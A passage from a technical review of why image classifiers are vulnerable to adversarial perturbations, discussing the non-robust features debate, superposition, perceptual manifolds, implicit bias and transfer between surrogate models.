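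Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original paper, accepted the result and argued that it strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, because a new network learns nothing from perturbations that don't transfer. When they added Nakkiran's dataset to their earlier plot of transfer against learning, it fell on the same trend line.

Ilyas et al. are less convincing in their answer to the suggestion that PGD picks up class features only as a side effect. They argued that if the effect were slight, a network trained under the fixed rule would mostly follow the visible object. Their network instead followed the perturbation more often, on 43.7% of images against 16.2%. But in Nakkiran's PGD run under the maximum norm, the network followed the visible object more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. In his Euclidean run, the network followed the perturbation slightly more often, but the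 perturbation budget was five times the one Ilyas et al. used. So which signal the network follows more often depends on the setup.

Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile signal. Every image is entirely black ($-1$) or entirely white ($+1$), with noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel fooled the trained network on almost every test image.

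The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data. Nakkiran argues that the network learns the right boundary early, but its output later has to change steeply over short distances to fit the wrong labels. The vulnerability doesn't appear if all the labels are correct or if training stops before the network overfits. This shows that overfitting can cause adversarial examples, but not how much of the vulnerability on photographs comes from it.

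### Robust features that leak into the labels

With random labels, a network may also learn from robust features that leaked into the relabelled images. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimates how much accuracy this could produce.

Goh trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and kept its ten class scores as features. The worst perturbation of a linear score can be calculated exactly, and at least 80% of the classifier's test predictions stayed the same under any change of Euclidean length 0.25. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten scores as input.

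With random labels, the new classifier got 23.5% of clean test images right, against 10% for guessing. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but the published figure for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, and the one for restricted ImageNet was 87.9%. Against 63.3%, the leak could explain about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. Goh regards the estimate as a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. It may also be too high, because the attack had a budget of 0.5 and some of these features may not be robust at that size.

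Under the fixed rule, the same procedure gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so robust features can't account for the full network's 43.7%. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly supply most of that accuracy. In later work, Mouton and colleagues used only random labels on their medical images and reasoned that any accuracy above chance must come from non-robust features alone, but Goh's measurement contradicts that.

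### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, used no perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, when it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18, trained only on these unaltered images with the first network's wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

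In a more extreme version, a small convolutional network learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST and then assigned digit labels to the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, such as "8" for a dress. A second network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels correctly classified 91.04% of MNIST digits. Adjusting the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of MNIST raised this to 94.5%.

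Wallace reads all of these results as distillation. The first network chose the wrong labels, so they carry information about that network, and the second network partly reconstructs the first by training on them. In a small example, Wallace gave random labels to 32 random points in a plane, trained a small network to fit them all, and moved each point until the network changed its answer. A new network trained on the moved points and the wrong answers classified 23 of the original 32 points correctly. Because the original labels were random, there were no general facts about the classes to learn, so the new network could only have picked up the old network's boundary.

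Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiments also worked between different architectures, so, as they had claimed, the second network must have learned the same features as the first. They explained Wallace's first result the same way, saying that a half-trained network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and that a new network can learn that association from the mistake.

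They also doubted that any collection of a network's answers is enough to reconstruct it. About $d+1$ consistent answers determine a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, but a deep network can fit a whole training set of another network's answers and still behave differently from it elsewhere. Nakkiran's dataset is their best evidence. The attacked network agreed with nearly all of the dataset's labels, yet training a new network on them reproduced none of the attacked network's accuracy on clean images. Distillation alone doesn't explain why a new network learns to classify clean images from ordinary PGD perturbations but not from Nakkiran's.

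### When perturbations alone are enough

A linear calculation shows why such faint signals can be learned, and why the two sides are partly describing the same thing. Suppose the old classifier predicts $+1$ or $-1$ from the sign of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ has length 1. Give each of $n$ images a random label $t_i$, and move the image a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction $t_iw$. Let the new classifier's weights be the average of the perturbed images, each multiplied by its label:

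$$v=\frac1n\sum_i t_i\,(x_i+\epsilon t_iw)=\frac1n\sum_i t_ix_i+\epsilon w.$$

Because the labels are random, the images' content mostly cancels, while the perturbations add up. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14 after subtracting the average image. Averaging 50,000 of these images with random signs leaves a remainder of length about 0.06. A perturbation of length 0.5 is only 1/28 as long as an image, but it is eight times as long as the remainder, so $v$ points within about 7 degrees of $w$. For Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, the old and new classifiers would agree on 96% of inputs.

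This calculation holds even if the old classifier is inaccurate or the perturbation is too small to change its answer. The new classifier copies the old one and performs about as well on clean images, which is Wallace's point. But $w\cdot x$ is also a feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition. If it predicts the class and a small change reverses it, then copying the classifier is the same as learning its non-robust feature.

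Under the fixed rule, the images' original content stays correlated with the new labels, so the size of the perturbation matters. In the two-dimensional example of Ilyas and colleagues, the classes differ widely in shape and narrowly in texture. If we swap the two labels and move every point by 0.5 towards its new label, the points now labelled $+1$ have an average shape of $-1.47$, which matches their old class, and an average texture of $0.25$, which matches their new one. A classifier fitted to these points by maximum likelihood classifies 92% of clean points correctly, even though every training label was wrong by the original standard. With perturbations of length 0.3, the average texture reaches only 0.05, the classifier relies on shape instead, and its accuracy drops to 26%. The change comes at a length of 0.34, which is just enough to move the centre of each class to the old boundary.

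These calculations show how learning from perturbations can work, but not how much of it happens in a ResNet trained on photographs.

Nakkiran drew another consequence from the fixed-rule experiment. Class names are arbitrary, so the same effect should appear when the labels are correct and only the images change. If someone perturbs every training image slightly towards the next class but keeps its label, a network trained on those images should often call clean cats "bird" and clean dogs "deer". Based on the published numbers, this argument predicts such errors on 43.7% of test images.

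A useful non-robust feature can also be built without any earlier network to copy. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at linear features of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs. For a feature $a\cdot x$, scaled to variance 1, the correlation with the label that remains under a Euclidean attack is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sqrt{a^{\mathsf T}\Sigma a}},$$

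where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the images. If the images have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along $a$, an attack of length 0.5 subtracts 5 from a correlation that can't exceed 1.

Goh took the directions along which the pictures vary, ordered from most to least variation, and plotted the usefulness of each against its robustness. The fine-detail directions were both less robust and less useful, and no single direction was clearly useful but fragile. Goh then added all the fragile directions, each with the sign that best matched the label, and the sum was both useful and fragile. This reproduces the toy case of many weak features on real photographs. The construction uses only the images and their labels, so at least some non-robust features exist in the data before any network learns them. This doesn't show that the perturbations of a deep network consist of such sums.

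### Superficial patterns and changed conditions

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks regarded the finding as one case of a familiar problem, in which a model learns superficial patterns that predict the label in its training data and fails when those patterns change. According to Engstrom and colleagues' summary of their comment, researchers studying distribution shift, meaning differences between training data and the data a model is later used on, had long held this view. An adversarial perturbation is then the worst such change within a small size limit.

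They supported the argument with networks trained and tested on ImageNet photographs that had been filtered to leave only the finest detail. The filtered photographs look uniformly grey to a person, but the networks reached 50% accuracy on 1,000 classes. The filter selected this detail without any attack on a network, so the result is independent evidence that photographs contain predictive patterns people don't notice.

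Gilmer and Hendrycks also objected to treating resistance to small perturbations as robustness in general. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on images with artificial fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. They argued that this training makes a model rely on different superficial patterns, which can also fail.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are only a fraction of the changes that matter, but disputed that the field had already understood the cause. They wrote that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear in better models, and had not connected it to features that help on clean data. The two accounts are compatible. The distribution-shift view explains why a network would rely on fragile patterns, but doesn't by itself predict that one network can learn from another's perturbations.

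### Fragile parts of visible objects

This report has so far described robust and non-robust features as separate signals, such as a dog's outline and an unrelated pattern in its fur. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people also see. For instance, the texture of a dog's nose is easy to alter and looks meaningless on its own, but it is part of the visible dog. They call such features entangled, unlike dataset artefacts that have nothing to do with the object.

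Their test used both kinds of dataset from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on perturbed images whose labels were either random or shifted by a fixed rule, so that only non-robust features would help predict the labels. They then tested these networks on images that a robust network had filtered, where only robust features should predict the class. If the two sets of features were unrelated, a network that had learned one should do no better than chance on the other.

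| Training | CIFAR-10, original test images | CIFAR-10, filtered | ImageNet-9, original test images | ImageNet-9, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 69.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 46.8% | 23.4% | 49.2% | 28.6% |
| Perturbed images, fixed rule | 21.9% | 14.3% | 38.3% | 24.4% |

The filter was a network trained against perturbations of length 0.5. ImageNet-9 is a set of small photographs of nine animal groups, so chance accuracy is about 11%, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10. With filters of other strengths, the fixed-rule network scored between 11.1% and 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and between 21.8% and 24.4% on ImageNet-9.

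Without entanglement, a network trained under the fixed rule should score below chance on CIFAR-10, because any robust feature it has learned points to the wrong class. Even the small margins above chance are therefore some evidence of entanglement. The filter is a bigger weakness than the size of the margins. Crawford and colleagues concluded from their 2026 replication that such filtered images still contain non-robust features, which could produce the same scores without any entanglement. ImageNet-9 therefore gives the idea reasonable support, and CIFAR-10 only a little.

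Springer and colleagues also tested how well one network can use another's features. They filtered CIFAR-10 test images through an ordinary ResNet-50, and a second ordinary ResNet-50 with different starting weights classified only 58.3% of the filtered images correctly. When the filter was a ResNet-50 trained against tiny perturbations of length 1/16, the figure rose to 79.9%. Their explanation is that a visible object has many small predictive parts, and two networks may learn different ones. If so, non-robust features could come from the data and still differ between networks.

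### Features that only some learning methods can use

All the networks in these experiments learned from labels, and the relabelled datasets came from networks that had also learned from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn in other ways. They tried three methods that don't need labels:

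- Contrastive learning alters each image in two ways, for example by cropping it, and trains the network to give both versions similar activations.
- Masked-image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to restore images after the addition of Gaussian noise.

They trained a network with each method on either the robust or the non-robust dataset, both built as in Ilyas and colleagues' work. They then froze the network's weights and trained a linear classifier on its activations, using the same dataset's labels. Relative usefulness is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images, divided by the accuracy reached when the same method is used to train on ordinary images.

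| Learning method | CIFAR-10, robust dataset | CIFAR-10, non-robust dataset | Tiny-ImageNet, robust dataset | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked-image | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

With robust images, every method kept at least two thirds of its usual accuracy. With non-robust images, supervised learning kept 91% on CIFAR-10, while the other methods kept between 31% and 51%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, the other methods kept less than 15%. Li and colleagues define a feature as truly useful only if it helps every method, and score it by its worst result across methods. By that standard, they regard non-robust features as shortcuts of supervised learning.

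Non-robust features with a ratio of 0.433 are still somewhat useful. Elsewhere in the same work, a contrastive network classified 78.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. If that was the baseline here too, training on the non-robust dataset gave about 34% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

The three methods could also score low even if the features do predict the class, because they give the network no information about which details the labels depend on. A faint pattern with a total length of 0.5 hardly affects the error in filling in a missing patch, and the cropping and recolouring in contrastive learning may scramble it.

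Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, using images that carried the non-robust features of networks trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, features from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy for another contrastive network, but only 18.7% for supervised learning and between 10% and 14% for masked-image modelling and diffusion. Features from a diffusion model gave 31.1% for diffusion and 14.1% for supervised learning. Contrastive and diffusion training thus have their own non-robust features, which the other methods largely cannot use. Features from masked-image networks were less specific to their method, since they gave contrastive learning 21.7%, nearly as much as the 22.2% they gave masked-image modelling.

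Perturbations transferred well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between networks trained with different methods, even when both were ResNets. Part of this gap came from the attack objective. When Li and colleagues perturbed images to raise the contrastive loss, the network's classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack that moved the activations away from their original values reduced it to 33.2%. Differences between attack objectives can therefore exaggerate differences between features.

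Their criticism of the robust dataset is less well supported. Using AutoAttack instead of PGD, they measured a robust accuracy of 3.4% at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and said the original finding gave a false sense of robustness. But an appendix gives 19.5% under AutoAttack when training includes random flips and crops, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported with PGD. Networks trained without labels stayed fragile even with flips and crops.

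This work limits the original claim but doesn't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues argued that useful non-robust features exist for supervised classification, and the supervised results agree with that. Networks trained on non-robust features correctly classify many unmodified test photographs. Li and colleagues compare such features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in training images that makes a network give a chosen answer, but the test photographs contain no planted pattern.

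### Three claims about class information

The fixed-rule experiment shows that perturbations can carry class information. Nakkiran and Goh reproduced the effect in 2019, and Crawford and colleagues in 2026.

Perturbations don't necessarily all carry real class information. Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferring perturbation for nearly every image, and the experiment with black and white squares shows that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile feature to learn. An ordinary PGD perturbation probably has both informative and uninformative parts, but none of these experiments measures the proportions. The transfer rate doesn't measure them either, because a perturbation can contain real class information that a second network doesn't use. *Natural Jammers* cites work from 2021 in which only a subset of non-robust features drove the wrong predictions, so even the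 informative part may not be what fools the network.

The correlation between fine detail and labels is in the photographs, and Goh's sum of weak directions shows that one can find it without a network. But whether a learner uses that correlation can depend on the training method, as the results of Li and colleagues show, so the claim that the information belongs to the data *whatever the learner* is too strong.

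The formal definition doesn't settle where the features are either. Nakkiran pointed out that every data distribution has non-robust features under this definition. Any robust feature can be turned into one by changing its values only at points that are close to real images but are not real images themselves. The new function agrees with the old one on all real images, but an attacker can reverse its output by moving an image slightly off the data. Such a function matters only if networks learn something like it, which the definition doesn't address. Goh described finding a definition that separates real fragile signals from such altered robust features as an open problem.

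## What inside a trained network makes it sensitive?

A fragile pattern in the images makes a network vulnerable only if the network learns to respond to it. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the image, so their definition can't explain why training produces networks that compute fragile features. Several newer explanations focus on what training builds inside the network.

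### Five internal features in two dimensions

Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents a property of its input, such as the presence of fur, by a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Such a direction is called an internal feature. A layer with $m$ units can have at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent many more properties than that. If most of these properties are absent from any one input, the layer can represent them with directions that are not at right angles. This is called superposition, and it makes the features interfere with one another.

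Suppose internal feature $i$ has the direction $v_i$, of length 1, and the activation $a_i$. The layer's activations are then $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$, and the later layers read feature $j$ by projecting $h$ onto $v_j$:

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is the interference. Now place five features in two dimensions, pointing at the corners of a regular pentagon. Each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, where $v_j\cdot v_i=0.309$, and two more distant features at 144 degrees, where it is $-0.809$. An attacker who raises both neighbours by $\delta$ and lowers the other two by $\delta$ moves the reading of the fifth feature by

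$$(2\times0.309+2\times0.809)\,\delta=2.24\,\delta,$$

although the fifth feature itself hasn't changed. With five directions at right angles, the reading would not move at all.

Ordinary inputs cause fewer errors. One fully active neighbour adds 0.309 to the reading, and a bias of $-0.31$ followed by a ReLU removes it. Two active neighbours add 0.618, which the bias does not fully cancel. Such combinations are rare in the training data, but an attacker can produce them on purpose.

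When $k$ feature directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, a change of length $\epsilon$ in the features can move one reading by $\epsilon\sqrt{k/m}$, compared with $\epsilon$ when there is no interference. The squared error therefore grows in proportion to $k/m$, the number of features per dimension. This fits an early result in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022), where vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

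### Changing superposition, then changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection in both directions. Their toy model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, with a length near 1 if the model has learned the feature and near 0 if it hasn't. The sum of the squared entries of $W$ is therefore roughly the number of learned features, and dividing it by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the features per dimension. (The printed formula divides by $n$, the number of features, which is 100, but that would not give a number per dimension.) The experimenters can measure this only because they know what the features are.

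Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition through the data. When each feature is absent from most inputs, interference rarely does harm, so the model packs in more features. They trained 30 models, varying the share of inputs that contained each feature from all of them to a tenth. They attacked each model with a single gradient step, a tenth as long as the average input, and measured the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the model had arranged its features in opposite pairs. They did not explain the dip. In an opposite pair, activating one feature only lowers the reading of the other, and the ReLU turns negative readings into zero, which may partly explain it.

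Changing how often features occur also changes the inputs used to test the attack. Gorton and Lewis expected this to make the sparser models look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs pass a gradient. It should therefore have hidden the effect rather than created it.

To test the reverse direction, Gorton and Lewis trained new models on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. At the same sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension, and in an example they examined closely, the ordinary model had twice the average interference of the robust one. The robust models also resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis describe this as robustness controlling superposition, but they changed the training, which could have affected robustness and superposition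 separately.

### The missing step in a real network

Nobody knows all the features inside an image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet18 indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few active units out of a much larger set. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild from the same number of active units.

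Gorton and Lewis compared four ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, one normally and three against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1, 3 and 5. With 8, 16 or 32 active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. They could think of no cause other than reduced superposition. But adversarial training may also make a network discard detail or confine its activations to fewer directions, and either change could make the activations easier to reconstruct.

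The experiment shows that adversarial training changes the autoencoder error. It doesn't show that superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness. They acknowledge that their evidence for this link is correlational.

They also found that, in the last stage of ResNet18, an average of 126 autoencoder units were active for clean images, 128 for FGSM examples and 351 for PGD examples. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features at once, as PGD does here. However, FGSM hardly raised the count, and an autoencoder might need extra units for any activations unlike those it was trained on.

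### A bottleneck that forces features together

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled superposition directly by putting a narrow layer before the class scores. In their artificial task, each input contains some evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network must pass this evidence through $m<k$ hidden units. The right answer can be recalculated after an attack, so a perturbation that changes the correct class doesn't count as a success.

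If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_c$ is the direction in which the network reads class $c$, the Euclidean perturbation that most favours class $t$ over class $y$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\mathsf T}(w_t-w_y).$$

The evidence for an unrelated class changes a lot whenever its direction in the hidden layer lines up with $w_t-w_y$. Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the formula's prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of zero. The agreement is less informative than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows a gradient. It would also hold in a linear network without superposition. Superposition accounts for the size of the changes to unrelated evidence.

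Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with bottlenecks of various widths. On CIFAR-100, for example, the network had to distinguish 100 classes using as few as 20 dimensions. The attacks again had the structure that interference between class directions predicts.

They call superposition sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The directions for CIFAR-10's ten classes can all be at right angles to each other in the 512 dimensions of ResNet-18's last hidden layer, yet ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are still vulnerable to attack. Interference between class directions therefore can't be the general cause, although features in earlier layers may still interfere. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers had no hidden layer, and small perturbations fooled them too.

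Superposition and non-robust features can both operate in one network. A network with enough capacity to avoid superposition could still learn a faint pattern that predicts "dog", and an attacker could still alter that pattern. Interference from superposition would add sensitivity to patterns unrelated to dogs. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to explain why a new network can learn the classes from relabelled adversarial examples. They argue that the perturbations contain useful combinations of features. But if each network's interference were arbitrary, a combination that meant "dog" in one network would not help another recognise real dogs. Their explanation therefore works only if the training data shape the interference, as Stevinson and colleagues propose.

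Ilyas and colleagues produced a partly robust network by ordinary training on filtered images. Comparing its interference with that of a network trained on the original photographs would test whether superposition is the main cause of vulnerability. If it is, the network trained on filtered images should have less interference. If both networks have the same amount, the gain in robustness would have to come from the missing non-robust features.

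### The set of images that a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues look at the input space instead. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. The cat manifold includes photographs of cats and any noise that the network confidently labels "cat".

To sample the set, they start from random pixel values and adjust them by gradient ascent on the probability of the class, stopping as soon as it passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways. The participation ratio is

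$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. It equals 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and 3,072 if CIFAR-10-sized samples vary equally in all of them. The two-nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with the distance to the second nearest. In $d$ dimensions the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds $r$ with probability $r^{-d}$, so in high dimensions the two distances are nearly equal. This method gives only a lower bound when $d$ is large, because filling the space would take exponentially many samples.

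| CIFAR-10 images sampled | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | n/a | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | 0% | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| A moderately robust network | 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | at least 295 (dog) and 470 (frog) |
| The most robust networks tested | above 70% | about 250 | about 150 |

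Across 18 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet. The relationship is loose, since the moderately robust network had almost the full number of dimensions for some classes. Only the most robust networks produced samples a person could recognise, such as horses, dogs and deer, and those came from the classes with the lowest dimensions.

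The dimension estimates describe how widely the samples spread. Strictly, the set itself has all 3,072 dimensions however robust the network is, because a continuous classifier that is more than 90% confident about an image stays so under a small enough change in any direction. For the least robust networks, the sampled images were so close to the starting noise that they were still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 therefore largely reflects the fact that a tiny change to noise can make an ordinary network confident of any class. This is already a form of adversarial vulnerability, so some correlation with robust accuracy is built into the measurement.

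The causal argument rests on a simplified model in which the perceptual manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues report that this falls from about 500 to about 50 as $d$ rises to 3,072. The distance itself falls from about 22 to 7, which is still 14 times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. The model gives a reason for the trend but doesn't explain why perturbations can be so small.

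Nobody changed the dimension alone in the real networks or trained any of them specifically to reduce it. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without one causing the other.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the only cause, because robust networks compress their whole perceptual manifold instead of just ignoring particular features. But ignoring many such features would also compress the manifold. A network that stopped responding to thousands of faint pixel patterns would need larger and more structured changes to its input before it became confident, so its samples would spread less. Separating the two explanations would require shrinking the perceptual manifold without adversarial training, leaving the useful non-robust features in the data, and checking whether robust accuracy rose.

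Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, tested something fairly close to such an intervention, though in the hidden layers. They trained one layer at a time and added a penalty that held the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value. Although trained without perturbed images, their networks lost accuracy more slowly under attack than a network trained in the usual way. The evidence is thin because the main experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST and small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, and tested them only with one-step FGSM and random noise, which are both weak tests.

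### Gradient descent and averaged features

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit its training data in many ways. Gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions and not others, even when the loss doesn't favor them. This tendency is called implicit bias, and researchers often credit it with making large networks accurate on new data. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that it can also make them vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

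The data consist of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, each with a label $y_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The cluster centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. Each data point is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 per coordinate. The clusters are far apart, so a classifier for these data need not be fragile.

A robust classifier is in fact easy to write down. It is a two-layer ReLU network with one unit per cluster,

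$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac4d\,\mu_j\cdot x-2\Big).$$

At the centre of a cluster, that cluster's unit has the value 2 and all the others are off. Frei and colleagues prove that this network classifies almost every point correctly, and that changing its answer takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$.

Training finds something else. Earlier work had shown that once a two-layer ReLU network fits all its training data, further training with very small steps moves its weights, apart from their overall scale, towards a stationary point of the problem

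$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every training example}.$$

Frei and colleagues prove that the network at every such stationary point classifies new data accurately if the training set has at least $k(\ln d)^2$ examples. They also prove that a single vector flips the network's prediction on almost all inputs when it is subtracted from those labelled $+1$ and added to those labelled $-1$. The vector is a multiple of $\sum_jy_j\mu_j$, and its length is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ if each label covers a fixed share of the clusters. The network's width makes no difference. Because the vector depends only on the data, it is a simple example of a universal perturbation that works on every network training might reach.

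A linear classifier with weights $\frac1d\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ shows why. It outputs the right label at every cluster centre, but it responds to all $k$ cluster directions at once, so an attacker can move the input slightly along each one and the effects add up. With 3,072 dimensions and 100 clusters at right angles, a perturbation of length $\sqrt{3072/100}\approx5.5$ brings the output at a centre to zero. For the network with one unit per cluster, the required length is $\sqrt{3072}/2$, or about 28.

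In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analyse the training process rather than its endpoint. They assume clusters exactly at right angles to each other, with unit noise, and train only the first layer of the network, starting from very small weights. They prove that the weights of each positive-side unit end up close to a multiple of the sum of all the positive cluster centres, and likewise for the negative side. The trained network is almost perfectly accurate on clean data, but its robust accuracy is almost zero at a perturbation radius of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

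They then give the network the cluster number of each training point instead of its two-way label. Gradient descent now learns one cluster per unit, and the two-way classifier built from the result is robust up to a radius of order $\sqrt d$. More detailed labels don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that fits the cluster labels with almost no loss and still averages enough to be fragile, so the robust result also depends on which solution gradient descent tends to find.

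Photographs are far from meeting these assumptions. For 100 clusters at right angles in 3,072 dimensions, Frei and colleagues' condition on the clusters allows noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.001. Li and colleagues' theorem needs $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, but their simulation with ten clusters, unit noise and 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging. They also grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two sets of five and trained one ResNet18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten. When both had to name the group, the network trained on ten labels was more robust to PGD. The benefit is limited, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from all ten labels and are still fragile. If averaging explains this fragility, each class must still contain many separate features, such as different poses and parts, that the network merges.

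This account explains how a network could learn to use non-robust features when robust ones would be enough. The projection of an input onto $\sum_jy_j\mu_j$ predicts the label but reverses under a small perturbation, so it is a useful non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it. Yet each cluster is robustly recognisable by itself.

It is also compatible with their relabelling result. Take the noise-free centres, move each one a distance $\epsilon$ along this direction towards the other label, and give it that label. A linear classifier that averages the relabelled points has weights

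$$\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{kd}}-\frac1k\Big)\sum_jy_j\mu_j.$$

Once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/k}$, the threshold for fooling the original classifier, the bracket is positive and the new classifier labels every clean centre correctly. Success in the fixed-rule experiment therefore doesn't show that a network had to use fragile features to be accurate.

The accounts differ over whether a robust network should be less accurate on clean images. If non-robust features carry information that robust ones lack, a network that stops using them should lose clean accuracy, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. In the cluster model, the robust network loses no accuracy. The implicit-bias account would gain support if a different optimiser made networks robust on the same photographs and labels without reducing clean accuracy. So far, robust networks are still less accurate on clean images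 than ordinary ones. This fits the lost-information explanation better, although adversarial training may simply be an inefficient way to reach a robust solution.

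## Why do surrogate models agree on some perturbations and disagree on others?

An attacker who computes a perturbation on a surrogate model relies on the target model being sensitive to the same change. Two networks trained separately on the same photographs end up with different weights, so their sensitivities never match exactly. Whether the perturbation transfers depends on how closely the two models' sensitivities match and on how large the perturbation is allowed to be.

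### The angle between two gradients

Suppose both models are linear near some image. The target's margin $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong one, and the target makes a mistake once the margin falls below zero. Let $g_S$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's margins. Under a Euclidean budget, the strongest attack on the surrogate moves the image a distance $\epsilon$ straight against $g_S$. This changes the target's margin by

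$$-\epsilon\,\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\|g_S\|_2}=-\epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The perturbation therefore reaches the target's boundary if

$$\cos\theta\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\epsilon\,\|g_T\|_2}.$$

Since $m/\|g_T\|_2$ is the distance from the image to the target's boundary, the required cosine is that distance divided by the budget.

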